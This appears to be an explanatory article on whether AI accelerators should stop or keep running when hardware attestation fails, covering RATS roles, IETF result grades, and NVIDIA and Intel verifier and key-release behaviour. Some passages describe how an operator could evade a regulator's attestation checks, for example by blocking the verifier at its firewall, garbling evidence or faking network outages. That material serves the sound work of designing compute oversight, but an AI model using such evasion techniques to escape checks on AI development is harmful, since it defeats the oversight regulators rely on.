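# Fail-open and fail-closed responses to failed attestation in AI clusters

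## Attestation and the choice between stopping and continuing

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centers. Many recent accelerators support attestation, in which the device signs a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote party checks the statement. Sometimes the check fails, or can't be carried out because the service that performs it is down. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, whether the accelerator then stops or keeps running. A fail-closed system stops it, while a fail-open system lets it keep running and usually logs the event for later review.

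Two features of AI clusters make this choice harder. Large training runs link thousands of accelerators so tightly that losing one can hold up all the others. The company that runs the chips also may not want the check to work.

### One attestation from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334, sets out a common vocabulary for the roles in attestation. The attester is the device that has to prove something about itself, the verifier checks the proof and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result. One machine can hold several of these roles at once.

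Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on rented GPUs. It encrypts the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and keeps the decryption key on its own server. That key server is the relying party, and each rented GPU is an attester.

When a GPU requests the key, the key server first gets a nonce (an unpredictable, single-use number) from the verifier and passes it to the GPU. The GPU collects its measurements, which are short cryptographic digests of its firmware and security settings. It then adds the nonce and signs the bundle with a private key held in its hardware to produce the evidence. Nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, so the signature must be newer than the nonce. Evidence recorded earlier will therefore fail verification.

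The key server forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the manufacturer has not revoked the device's certificate, and that the measurements match the reference values, which are the measurements approved firmware should produce. These checks require collateral, which is data that does not come with the evidence. NVIDIA, for example, runs separate services for verification, reference values and revocation status. A verifier that cannot reach its collateral may be unable to finish these checks even when the evidence is good. Users of NVIDIA's system also have to take much of it on trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's confidential computing system for GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

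The verifier then signs a result and sends it back. The result may be a yes or no, or a set of graded findings. The key server reads it and either releases or withholds the key.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model. In their alternative, the passport model, the device collects the result itself and can store it and show it to several relying parties, so a device with a stored result can keep satisfying them for a while after the verifier goes down.

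For how long depends on how stale a result the relying party will accept. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The GPU may have taken the measurements themselves at boot, weeks earlier, and its state can change the moment after it signs. Birkholz and colleagues treat some gap as unavoidable and have the relying party set a limit on it. In the example, the key server would permit an operation only while

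time of the operation − time the nonce reached the key server < threshold.

A training run that lasts for weeks will outlast most sensible thresholds for the age of attestation evidence. A relying party that needs to know the chips' state throughout the run therefore has to repeat the attestation, which can fail each time.

### What fail-open and fail-closed mean

Only the last step in this sequence can stop a chip. Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier's judgment of the evidence from the decision about what to do next. The verifier's owner writes the policy for accepting evidence, and the relying party's owner writes the policy for acting on the verifier's results. Two relying parties can therefore respond differently to the same bad result. For example, a key server might refuse the key while the cluster's scheduling software only marks the machine for maintenance.

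On their account, a system that cannot prove it is in a good state can have its access reduced, be taken out of service, or be flagged for repair. A bank's server might refuse to transact with it. In one of their use cases, a watchdog timer inside a protected part of the device forces a reboot unless fresh results about the device's health keep arriving. This defeats malware that keeps control of a machine by blocking restarts.

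Fail-open and fail-closed describe the action a system takes, not the attestation result. Under a fail-closed policy, the device or job stops, or does not start, unless attestation has succeeded. Under a fail-open policy, the device or job keeps running when attestation fails or is missing, usually with a log entry for later review. A fail-closed policy treats a missing result the same as a failed one, so a verifier outage, in which the verifier, its collateral or the network path to it is unavailable, stops the system even if nothing is wrong with any of its chips.

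A single system can also fail closed at first and fail open later. The key server above fails closed at the start because it releases no key without an attestation result. Once the GPU has the key, though, the server can no longer stop the job by withholding it. If a later attestation fails, the job continues unless the relying party has been given another way to stop it. Birkholz and colleagues lean towards failing closed. In their architecture, a relying party does not assume by default that a device is compliant, and they warn against allowing continued use after a result has gone stale. They leave it to whoever builds the system to work out how to take back a key that is already in a chip's memory.

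Security engineers tend to regard failing open as a fault. MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses lists "Failing Open" as another name for *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE says designers do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Calling the behavior a weakness somewhat prejudges the choice, because the label leaves out the harm that stopping might cause.

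The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the two terms more even-handedly. *Fail secure* means a shutdown that preserves the system's secure state but might still damage some resource, while *fail safe* means a shutdown that prevents damage to specified data, property or life but might still allow a security compromise. Fail-closed attestation is meant to fail secure, and whether it also fails safe depends on what the chips were doing when they stopped.

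In attestation, failing "open" means that the work goes through, as coolant does through an open valve. The word can also confuse readers because in electrical engineering it often means the reverse. When a circuit breaker opens, its contacts separate and the current stops. The electronics site All About Circuits uses both senses in one discussion of fail-safe design, where a breaker trips "open" to cut off excessive current and a coolant valve should open when it loses power so that coolant keeps flowing.

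### Why one missing accelerator can stall thousands

A large training run proceeds in steps. At each step, every accelerator processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then average these changes and all apply the same update. The training is synchronous, meaning that no accelerator can properly begin the next step until all the others have contributed. Developers accept the waiting because it keeps every copy of the model identical, and letting fast chips run ahead on outdated weights tends to make training less stable. The largest models also do not fit on one chip, so each accelerator holds a piece of the model that its immediate neighbors lack. If it drops out, they cannot complete the calculation.

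When one accelerator in a training job stops, the others sit idle until the software times out. Typically the operator then swaps in a spare machine and restarts the job from its last saved checkpoint. Some training software can continue with a smaller group, which reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs as an example of what a frontier developer uses to train a system. It adds that chips in large clusters fail often enough that any control scheme must allow for replacements.

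A rule written for a single chip can therefore affect the whole training job. Attestation may widen the effect, since Birkholz and colleagues make the trustworthiness of a composite device depend on the appraisal of all its parts, so one GPU that fails appraisal could disqualify an eight-GPU server. MITRE's standard advice for avoiding insecure failures is to divide a product up so that a fault in one part doesn't affect the rest, and synchronous training is nearly the opposite of that. Halting an accelerator does less damage when a cluster is serving a finished model, because separate copies of the model answer separate requests and the cluster loses the capacity of only one copy.

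### Protecting secrets from the operator, and checking the operator

The right default also depends on who is asking for the attestation. Here "operator" means the company that runs the machines.

The relying party is often a customer or model owner who wants to keep secrets from the operator, as in the example of the rented GPUs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case in which a manufacturer sells devices that run its machine-learning model, and releases the model or its key only after a device passes attestation, because the customer who bought the device might be the attacker. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts NIST security controls to AI systems, provides for accelerators that let a data provider confirm, without trusting the host computer, that the chip is legitimate and its firmware authorized before sending anything sensitive. In all these cases the relying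 party has something the operator lacks, so it can simply withhold it if attestation fails, with nothing to undo afterwards. An operator who wants the customer's business has a reason to keep attestation working.

A regulator, chipmaker or treaty partner can also use attestation to check the operator itself, for example to verify how many chips it has joined together or how much computation a training run has used. O'Gara and colleagues expect some actors to have a strong incentive to evade such mechanisms. They warn that if the verifier cannot reliably tell which devices belong to a cluster, an adversary could report some of its training and conceal the rest. The operator already has the chips, the data, the electricity and its own model, so a regulator has no key to withhold unless the chipmaker builds one in, such as an operating licence that expires.

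*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study of accelerators that can enforce rules on their own use, pairs covert adversaries with tamper evidence, and overt adversaries with an enclosure that can permanently disable the accelerator. In the usual sense of these terms, a covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape notice, and an overt one does not mind exposure. The same distinction plausibly applies to fail-open policies, because a log entry can deter only an operator who fears what a reviewer will find.

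One possible policy is to let a running job continue whenever the verifier is unreachable and to log the gap. This is probably the right default for a model owner on rented GPUs. Every GPU passed attestation before it received the key. If a GPU wipes its memory at reset, an operator who resets it to load altered firmware loses the key, and the GPU must pass attestation again to get it back. Replacement GPUs have to wait, because the key server releases nothing without an attestation result, but the owner keeps the run going at little added risk. If a regulator relies on the same default to check that the operator trains nothing above a permitted size, the operator can block the verifier's address at its own firewall, run any job for as long as it likes, and blame the logged gap on the network.

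## The different ways attestation can fail

A relying party that does not get a good result may have learned that a GPU runs altered firmware, or only that somebody's server is down. A fail-closed policy treats the two alike, but they may deserve different responses. It helps to separate five events:

- Contradicted evidence: the evidence conflicts with the reference values, or its signature is invalid.
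- Unreadable evidence: the evidence arrives, but the verifier cannot interpret some or all of it.
- Missing collateral: the verifier can read the evidence but lacks a reference value, certificate or revocation status that it needs, or has only an expired one.
- Verifier malfunction: the verifier breaks down while checking the evidence.
- No answer: the relying party receives nothing.

A verifier outage can show up as missing collateral, a malfunction or no answer, depending on which part is down.

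Only contradicted evidence gives the relying party a reason to distrust the chip itself. After any of the other events, it knows about as little about the chip as it did before. The events also differ in who can fix them and how many chips they affect. An operator can reset a GPU that sends bad measurements, but only the manufacturer can publish a missing reference value, and only whoever runs the verifier can restart it. Bad measurements will usually come from one machine at a time, while a broken verifier causes attestation to fail for every chip that depends on it.

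Even contradicted evidence can have causes other than an attack. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes mismatched measurements to incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. The Python edition of the guide adds that an invalid signature may come from corruption, tampering or a software bug in the device, and that a GPU in developer mode can produce a mismatch. A relying party that stops chips only for contradicted evidence will still sometimes stop the chips of an honest operator who left a GPU in developer mode.

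### How the IETF draft grades results

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 9334, is working on a standard for attestation results more detailed than a yes or no. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier grade up to eight aspects of a device separately, including its hardware, its configuration and the software loaded in its memory. Each grade is a whole number from −128 to 127 and belongs to one of four tiers.

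| Tier | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier asserts nothing about this aspect |
| Affirming | 2 to 31, −2 to −32 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95, −33 to −96 | The verifier has reservations about this aspect |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127, −97 to −128 | The verifier finds the device untrustworthy in this respect |

Outside the "none" tier, positive numbers stand for standard reasons and negative numbers for non-standard ones. For hardware, 2 means genuine and supported, 32 means genuine but with known vulnerabilities, 96 means recognized but untrustworthy, and 97 means the verifier should recognize the hardware or firmware but does not. If several values could apply, the verifier must choose from the worst tier.

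Four values do most to tell failures apart, and each has the same meaning for every aspect:

- 0: the evidence is insufficient for a conclusion.
- 1: the evidence contains elements that the verifier cannot evaluate, for example because it is the wrong type of evidence.
- −1: the verifier malfunctioned during the appraisal.
- 99: cryptographic validation of the evidence failed. This value is in the contraindicated tier.

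A forged signature and a malfunctioning verifier therefore get very different grades, where a yes-or-no result would be "no" for both.

Code 1 could be fairly common on AI servers, which often combine processors from different vendors. At an IETF working-group meeting, Jun Zhang presented a proposal for appraising one machine with several verifiers, whose first use case was a server with a CPU and a GPU. He said some vendors keep their appraisal policies private to protect intellectual property. A verifier that has only one vendor's policy may be able to judge only part of the evidence.

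The codes do not correspond one-to-one with the five events. Missing collateral has no code of its own. A verifier without the right reference value could plausibly report 0 because it can't reach a conclusion, 1 because it doesn't recognize the firmware, or 97 because it should recognize the firmware but doesn't. Two verifiers could therefore grade the same chip very differently, since 97 is a judgment against the device and the other two values are no judgment at all. Mismatches have no single code either. Unrecognized software in memory gets 33, which is only a warning.

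A relying party can also lose information that the verifier had. Voit and colleagues want the relying party to treat 0 exactly like a missing entry, but elsewhere in their draft a missing entry means that the aspect does not apply to the evidence. They also let a relying party fall back on the tier when it does not know how to handle a particular grade. It then can't tell unreadable evidence (1) from a verifier malfunction (−1), because both grades are in the same tier.

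A verifier can report its own malfunction with the code −1 only if it still works well enough to sign and send a result. If it has crashed completely, it sends nothing, and the relying party has no code to act on.

Voit and colleagues let the relying party decide how to respond. It can allow or refuse an exchange of information, connect the device only to a particular environment, or impose limits such as a lower data rate. In the procedure they consider reasonable, the relying party allows the exchange only if every mandatory aspect is affirming and no disqualifying aspect is contraindicated. A −1 on a mandatory aspect therefore blocks the exchange just as a 99 would, and the finer codes change the outcome only if the relying party writes a policy that uses them. The procedure covers whether to deal with a device at all, and offers little guidance on what to do about a training job that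 is already running.

The draft is some way from being a standard. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page gives November 2023 as the target for the working group's final review. The version that Voit and colleagues posted in August 2025 expired in February 2026, and they posted version 10 on 18 May 2026. Version 10 will expire on 19 November 2026 unless they replace it, and its security considerations section is still a placeholder. A companion draft, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), defines a message format for sending the grades to relying parties.

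### What NVIDIA's results can distinguish

NVIDIA's verifier reports its findings as claims, which are named fields with values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for whether the measurements match, whether the nonce matches, whether the verifier could fetch the reference manifests, and the status of the certificates. A reference manifest is a file of reference values for one version of the driver or of the VBIOS, the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's remote verification service also has a list of numbered errors.

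The table matches the five events to version 3.0 of the claims and to the numbered errors. This matching is an inference, since neither NVIDIA nor Voit and colleagues provide one.

| Event | Nearest code in the IETF draft | NVIDIA claim fields | NVIDIA service errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted evidence | 99 for an invalid signature, otherwise a warning or contraindicated value | Measurement result "fail"; nonce match or report signature "false"; certificate "revoked" | 4010 (nonce mismatch), 4013 (invalid signature), 5002 (revoked certificate) |
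| Unreadable evidence | 1 | Report parsed or architecture check "false" | 4006 (unparseable evidence), 4012 (unsupported GPU architecture) |
| Missing collateral | None of its own; 0, 1 or 97 | Manifest fetched "false"; certificate "expired"; revocation status "unknown" | 4011 (expired certificate), 5001 (revocation query failed), 5008 and 5009 (no manifest) |
| Verifier malfunction | −1 | None | 5000 (internal server error), 5005 (could not generate the result) |
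| No answer | None | None | None |

The claims have no field for a verifier malfunction. When NVIDIA's remote service encounters an error, it returns the error code with an empty claim. An internal server error and an invalid signature therefore look the same to a relying party that reads only the claims.

The number of an NVIDIA attestation error doesn't reliably indicate whether the fault is temporary. Error 5002 means a revoked certificate, and 5013 means an invalid signature on a reference manifest. On the web, codes that begin with 4 conventionally indicate a problem with the request, and codes that begin with 5 indicate a problem with the server. Software that followed this convention and treated every NVIDIA error in the 5000s as a temporary server fault would keep retrying in both cases.

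Some values can have more than one cause. The "manifest fetched" field is false both when the file doesn't exist and when the verifier could not download it. The remote service has separate errors for a missing file (5009) and a failed download (5008), but NVIDIA's administrator tool has one error for a manifest it could not fetch, which the guide attributes to missing files or network problems. Similarly, a certificate status of "invalid" can mean that the certificate is bad or that its status is unknown.

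The measurement result field comes from RFC 9711, the IETF's standard for attestation tokens, which defines four outcomes: success, fail, not run and absent. "Not run" covers errors such as running out of memory, and "absent" means there was no measurement to compare. NVIDIA lists only success and fail, so a comparison that never ran presumably appears as a failure or not at all.

Even when attestation gives a clear result, a badly written policy can lead to the wrong decision. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* gives an example policy that refuses by default and accepts a set of GPUs if the measurement result for each one counts as true. But the result is text, and Rego, the policy's language, counts any text as true. Read literally, the example rejects a GPU whose measurement result is missing and accepts one whose result is "fail".

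### Five hard cases

Real incidents can straddle these events or fit one event for several quite different reasons.

| Case | What the verifier can establish | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware without published reference values | The signature is valid, but no reference values exist for the reported version | Whether the firmware is a genuine new release, an unsupported version or an altered one |
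| Certificate revoked for a flaw across a product line | The manufacturer has revoked the certificate, and perhaps the reason | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw on this chip |
| Dead GPU | At most, that an expected GPU has sent no evidence | Whether the GPU is broken, misconfigured, unplugged or working elsewhere |
| Nonce that expires at a slow verifier | The evidence matches the nonce, and when it arrived | Whether any delay before arrival was congestion or the operator's doing |
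| Operator who cuts the network | At most, that the verifier is working normally for other sites | Whether the cause is a fault, an outside attack or the operator's choice |

NVIDIA generates reference values as part of each driver and VBIOS build and distributes them from one central repository, according to the *Introduction* to its reference manifest service. In principle, then, new firmware should not cause trouble. But *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, points to a report that the repository had no file for one VBIOS version of the H200 GPU. The repository had since added a file for a newer version, but not for the one in the report.

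An operator can also install an update that the verifier does not yet support, which is why NVIDIA's *Compatibility* page recommends the latest verifier for the most recent drivers. A single upgrade could therefore leave the verifier without the collateral it needs or with evidence it cannot read. The operator cannot always go back to the old firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out downgrading its Hopper server firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. A strict fail-closed policy could thus leave an operator who installed an update promptly with unusable servers. The manufacturer could prevent most such cases by publishing the reference values before it ships the firmware.

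When a certificate is revoked for a product-wide flaw, the relying party learns that the design is flawed but not whether a particular chip was compromised. Ignoring the revocation is still risky, because if the flaw lets an attacker extract signing keys, the attacker can forge evidence with valid signatures. Under the IETF draft, the verifier could grade the hardware 32 (known vulnerabilities) or 96 (untrustworthy), and only 96 is a contraindication.

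NVIDIA's attestation claims include the reason for a revocation, with a separate warning field if the reason is a "hold". In ordinary certificate practice, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, so a relying party could respond to it more mildly than to a stolen key. The choice of response matters because clusters often contain thousands of accelerators of the same model, and one revocation could make all of them fail attestation on the same day.

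A dead GPU computes nothing, so it does not need to be stopped. The relying party has to notice that the GPU is missing and then decide whether the rest of the job may continue. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims had a field for whether at least one GPU was available. That field would still be true if only seven of a server's eight GPUs were working, and version 3.0 does not list it. To detect a missing GPU, a relying party would need its own inventory of the GPUs that should attest.

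A GPU can fail to respond for non-malicious reasons. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix warns that one firmware version, in one security mode, might make a GPU "fall off the bus" during boot, meaning the host computer loses contact with it. Red Hat's issue tracker describes a version of its Linux system that lacked cryptographic components needed for the secure handshake between the driver and the GPU. The driver failed to load, so even a working GPU could not have attested.

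A slow verifier can cause many healthy chips to fail attestation. Suppose a relying party accepts results for 60 seconds after it issues a nonce, and the verifier can appraise 50 GPUs a second. If 10,000 GPUs in a cluster request appraisal at the same moment, the verifier needs 200 seconds to appraise them all. Only the first 3,000 meet the deadline, and the other 7,000 fail even though they are healthy. If those 7,000 immediately retry with new nonces, 4,000 of them will miss the deadline again.

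The IETF draft can make this kind of lateness hard to recognize. Voit and colleagues describe a variant of the passport model in which the device adds fresh evidence to its stored results to show that it is still in the same state. If the gap between the original and fresh evidence is too long or uncertain, the relying party discards all the grades. It does the same if a signature is invalid, so late and forged evidence look the same after this step. A verifier that recorded and signed the arrival time of each request would help, because the relying party could then excuse any delay that began after the evidence arrived.

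Attestation gets no answer if someone cuts the network, but many ordinary faults have the same effect, and these are harder to trace when one verifier depends on another. Intel offers one option in which its verification service checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. If the connection between the two services broke, GPU attestation could fail even though the operator's site and Intel's service were working normally.

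### Accidents and deliberate silence

The classification works best when everyone involved wants attestation to succeed. An operator with something to hide can choose how its attestation fails. If altered firmware would produce contradicted evidence, the operator can garble the evidence on its way out or send nothing. A policy that stops chips for contradicted evidence but tolerates missing evidence would therefore mostly catch careless operators.

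More detailed codes would not solve this, because no code can be issued until something is received, and a chip cannot report a broken connection over that same connection. The relying party can look for other clues, such as whether the verifier is answering other sites, whether a second network route has also failed, and whether every chip stopped responding or only those in one job. These can help locate the fault and make an accident seem more or less likely. But the operator controls the switches and cables at its own site, so it can imitate most accidents, or wait for a real outage and prolong it.

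The relying party receives nothing for an hour whether a digger cuts the cable to a data center or the operator unplugs it. Someone may find the severed cable later, but the relying party has to decide what the chips may do during that hour.

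## What confidential GPU systems do today

Vendors describe in detail what must happen before a job starts on a confidential GPU, but say much less about what happens if attestation fails later. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts and isolates a job so that the company running the machine can't read the job's data. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a setting on the GPU or withholding the model's decryption key can keep such a job from starting.

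### The GPU ready state

A GPU in confidential-computing mode runs no workloads until someone puts it into the "ready" state. Attestation does not do this automatically. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation software, the user or the cluster's control software must set the state with the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. Whoever runs the command can wait for a good attestation result first, but the command does not give the GPU a result to check.

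Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs*, updated in July 2026, instructs the user to run this command after each reboot. The user first confirms that confidential-computing mode is on, but this check relies on a status report from software on the same machine, without signed evidence or a verifier. The user can attest the GPU before running the command, but the page's steps do not include attestation.

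This implies that whoever has administrator rights in the virtual machine, not the GPU, enforces the gate, probably through a startup script. The same hardware fails closed if the script sets the ready state only after a successful attestation, and fails open if the script sets it at every boot regardless. The script's author also decides what happens when the verifier does not answer.

That is a reasonable arrangement for customers who control the virtual machine and want to protect their own data, because skipping the check mostly endangers themselves. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to check the operator, because the operator can type the command.

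A model owner using somebody else's machine is in a better position, because it can require attestation of the software that enables the GPU. NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide describes a container system in which a program inside the virtual machine prepares the GPU early in the boot process. The verifier also checks measurements of the virtual machine's software, so an altered startup program should cause a mismatch, though this only matters if the model owner has something to withhold.

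The ready state could also serve as a stop switch, since running the same command with a 0 takes the GPU out of that state. Google Cloud warns that the user must then reboot the virtual machine to use the GPU again, and does not describe what happens to work in progress. If a script withdrew the ready state every time the verifier timed out, a one-minute fault could force a reboot of every affected virtual machine.

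### No key without attestation

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture, a recommended design for others to copy, for running proprietary models on customers' premises. NVIDIA intends the design to let model owners keep control of their weights and customers keep control of their data. The open-source version reached general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

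NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows much the same sequence as the earlier rented-GPU example, with a key broker in place of the key server. Kubernetes, which schedules work across the cluster, starts the job as a pod (its basic unit of work) inside a confidential virtual machine. The evidence covers the CPU, the virtual machine and the workload as well as the GPU. The pod can decrypt the model and answer requests only after the broker releases the key.

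For the model owner, this makes up for the weakness of the ready state. An operator who sets the GPU to ready without attestation cannot run the owner's model on it, but can still run anything else it has.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists faults that a deployer should provoke on purpose, and the result each should produce:

| Fault | Result NVIDIA expects |
|---|---|
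| Altered workload, virtual machine or launch settings | The pod does not receive the key |
| GPU not in the required confidential-computing mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed |
| Expired or missing collateral | Attestation fails before key release |
| Key service down, or its policy refuses the request | The workload fails closed with an error the operator can act on |
| Model owner has disabled the key | Decryption fails during boot or startup |

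NVIDIA expects the same results in a version of the tests for virtual machines without containers. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* repeats the requirement as a checklist of faults that "all must fail closed", including an altered virtual machine image, a GPU in the wrong mode and expired collateral.

The pod therefore gets no key if the key service is down, if the service deliberately refuses, if the collateral has expired, or if the software has been altered. NVIDIA wants the error messages to differ, however. A mismatch should produce a denial with a reason code, missing collateral should produce an error that names what is missing, and a failed key service should produce one that identifies the key and the policy version. Although the job stays stopped, the operator can then tell whether to inspect a machine, renew a certificate or restart a server.

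NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* combines failing closed with a security log that records every attestation and key-release decision, along with the time, the identities of the workload and verifier, and the reason for any failure. The log excludes keys, prompts and customer data.

Under the same document's "break-glass" rule for emergencies, the operator may restart, delete, reschedule or replace a pod to restore service, but does not get unencrypted keys or interactive access that would bypass the model owner's protections. If an emergency repair changes a component that attestation measures, the existing policy blocks the release of production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* applies much the same rule to planned firmware and driver updates, requiring the deployer to update the reference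 values before the broker releases production keys again.

During an outage of the key service, the operator can stop or move the model but can't start it. Some of the usual remedies make matters worse. Restarting a pod that seems unhealthy is normally harmless, but a pod that restarts while the key service is down loses its key and can't get another.

### Jobs that are already running

The rest of NVIDIA's architecture suggests that its statement that a "workload fails closed" when the key service is down applies only to starts and restarts, though the wording could also cover running jobs. The flow ends when the pod begins to serve requests. When a model owner disables a key, the expected failure comes "during boot or startup". Appendix D says that emergency disablement stops key release, but doesn't mention pods that already have the key. None of these documents describes periodic re-attestation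 or a way to take back a key from a running pod.

Suppose ten pods are serving a model when the key service goes down for an hour. All ten already have their keys, so they keep working. After twenty minutes one crashes, and its replacement can't start without a key. The other nine keep running until the key service returns. If the operator had restarted all ten when the outage began, the model would have been unavailable for the rest of the hour. This example follows from the flow NVIDIA describes and assumes nobody has added further checks.

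NVIDIA says that confidential computing provides no availability guarantees and recommends running several copies of the same service. This protects against the crash of a single pod, but it helps less if every copy needs the same key service to restart. The general release does not cover a backup key service, and NVIDIA's configuration template leaves it to the operator to keep one.

A synchronous training run would be more exposed than this, because one replacement machine without a key could hold up all the others. But NVIDIA designed the architecture for inference (running finished models), and its tests do not cover training jobs that span many machines.

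The architecture is therefore fail-closed at the start of a job and, by omission, fail-open afterwards. The unattested interval, the time during which an accelerator runs without a current successful attestation, can be as long as the job. For example, Intel publishes a sample attestation token that expires 300 seconds after it is issued. A pod that used such a token to obtain a key and then ran for 30 days would have an unexpired result for only the first five minutes.

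The checks recur more often than that suggests, because machines restart for many reasons. NVIDIA's list of events for the operator's runbook includes node reboots, pod restarts, GPU resets and certificate rotation. Google Cloud warns that restarting one of the GPU's background services can break the GPU's secure connection and require a reboot. Each new start triggers another attestation, but nobody chooses the timing for security reasons. An attacker who alters a running system without restarting it would not trigger one.

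A model owner could add a recurring check to its own workload. For example, the program could request a new key from the broker every hour and exit if it did not receive one. An operator who removed the check would change the workload's measurement, so the broker would not release the first key to the altered version. NVIDIA's flow does not include this check, and adding it would bring back the problem of what to do when the broker is merely down.

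Cloud companies also attest their own servers, and NVIDIA's advice on this is closer to fail-open. *Workload Isolation*, part of an NVIDIA guide for cloud operators, explains that measured boot leaves an audit trail of the software a machine has loaded but does not prevent bad events. The cloud's control software collects measurements from each server and compares them with approved values. The guide does not prescribe a response to a mismatch, so an operator could follow it and still log the mismatch and continue.

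### Dependence on remote verifiers

A key broker may depend on several other services to release a key. NVIDIA's architecture uses Trustee, an open-source key broker and attestation service. NVIDIA says that Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote verification service by default. An outage of that service can therefore prevent a customer from starting a model, even if the customer hosts Trustee on its own premises.

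Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, depends on NVIDIA in the same way when it attests a CPU and its GPUs together, which Intel calls composite attestation. Intel (2026) warns that Intel Trust Authority issues no token if NVIDIA's service is slow, times out or is unavailable. The relying party then does not receive the CPU's result, even if the CPU passed. The nonce can also expire during a long delay. Intel recommends that client software retry, which should be enough for a brief fault, but its advice does not cover what the relying party should do if retries keep failing.

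Intel Trust Authority can issue a token for a CPU with known security flaws. Intel's sample token with the five-minute lifetime, for example, gives the CPU's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories that apply to it. The relying party decides whether the flaws matter, and it can use these details to write a policy for outdated CPUs. During an outage of NVIDIA's service, however, the relying party has no token on which to base a policy.

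Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which checks the evidence without calling NVIDIA's verification service but still relies on remote sources for NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the same setup for NVIDIA's own tool. Intel says its local verifier does not yet handle errors the same way as NVIDIA's remote service, so software that classifies failures by their error messages may need separate rules for each.

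The quality of NVIDIA's remote attestation service depends partly on the customer's arrangement with the company. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require API keys, which identify the customer making a request, and would limit the rate of requests without one. Intel warns that NVIDIA doesn't guarantee service levels for requests without a key, and strongly recommends using one in production. The terms for the free research tier, last modified in January 2025, exclude it from the service level agreement and allow only internal testing, development and research (NVIDIA, 2025). A company whose production cluster relied on the free tier and failed closed would be breaking those terms, and the service might slow down when thousands of GPUs restart together.

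### One result for eight GPUs

Intel accepts at most eight GPUs in one attestation request. At that limit, attesting O'Gara and colleagues' example cluster of 100,000 GPUs once would take at least 12,500 requests. Each request produces its own result, and the relying party has to work out what the combined results mean for the cluster.

For each request, Intel returns an overall pass or fail and separate findings for each GPU. In one of its examples, the first GPU passes, but the second has driver and firmware versions that do not match the reference manifests, so the overall result is a fail. Intel notes that a relying party can use the separate findings to quarantine a GPU or take it offline. But the sample policies on the same page, which many developers will presumably copy, all require an overall pass, so one failing GPU in an eight-GPU request disqualifies the other seven.

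Removing only the bad GPU can also be difficult. In the multi-GPU configuration of NVIDIA's architecture, every GPU on the host must be in confidential-computing mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so an operator may have to take the whole server out of service or physically repair it. Even before attestation begins, one of Intel's client programs reports an error for the whole machine if it finds a single GPU of an unsupported type.

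Policies also need to handle the separate findings carefully. In Intel's example, the failed GPU's measurement result is "comparison-fail", so a policy that rejected only the exact word "fail" would let this GPU through. Intel's sample policy avoids this mistake by accepting only "success".

### Settings that tolerate old or suspended collateral

Some vendor settings make attestation less sensitive to outages. The most precise of them concerns certificate revocation. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache for answers from the revocation service, which the verifier can reuse instead of asking again. (OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, is the standard way to ask whether an issuer has revoked a certificate.) Whoever configures the verifier sets a limit on how long it keeps an answer, but the answer's own date for the next update caps that limit:

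storage time = min(configured limit, time until the next update).

If the configured limit is 24 hours and the next update is due in 6, the verifier keeps the answer for 6 hours. During that time, it can use the stored answer if the revocation service fails, but it would also miss a new revocation. The cache does not help with a certificate that the verifier has never looked up. Each GPU has its own certificate, so a replacement GPU could fail attestation during an outage while all the existing ones pass.

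Reference values are easier to store. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* documentation describes an option to read them from local files, and the company's configuration template allows a local cache of collateral instead of a connection to NVIDIA's servers. *Customer-Managed Attestation*, also from NVIDIA, describes a more complete product called Trust Outpost, which keeps reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises. NVIDIA offers it by agreement for very large deployments and for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Someone presumably still has to bring in new revocation data before the old data expires.

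Another setting, NV_ALLOW_HOLD_CERT in NVIDIA's older Python toolkit, lets attestation succeed when the certificate for a reference manifest is on hold, meaning the issuer has suspended it. Socket's *nv-attestation-sdk* page, which reproduces the toolkit's documentation, lists the option as off by default and mentions no time limit. An operator who turned it on to get through a brief suspension could easily forget to turn it off. The option applies to the certificates behind the reference values, so it would not let a GPU pass attestation if the GPU's own certificate were on hold.

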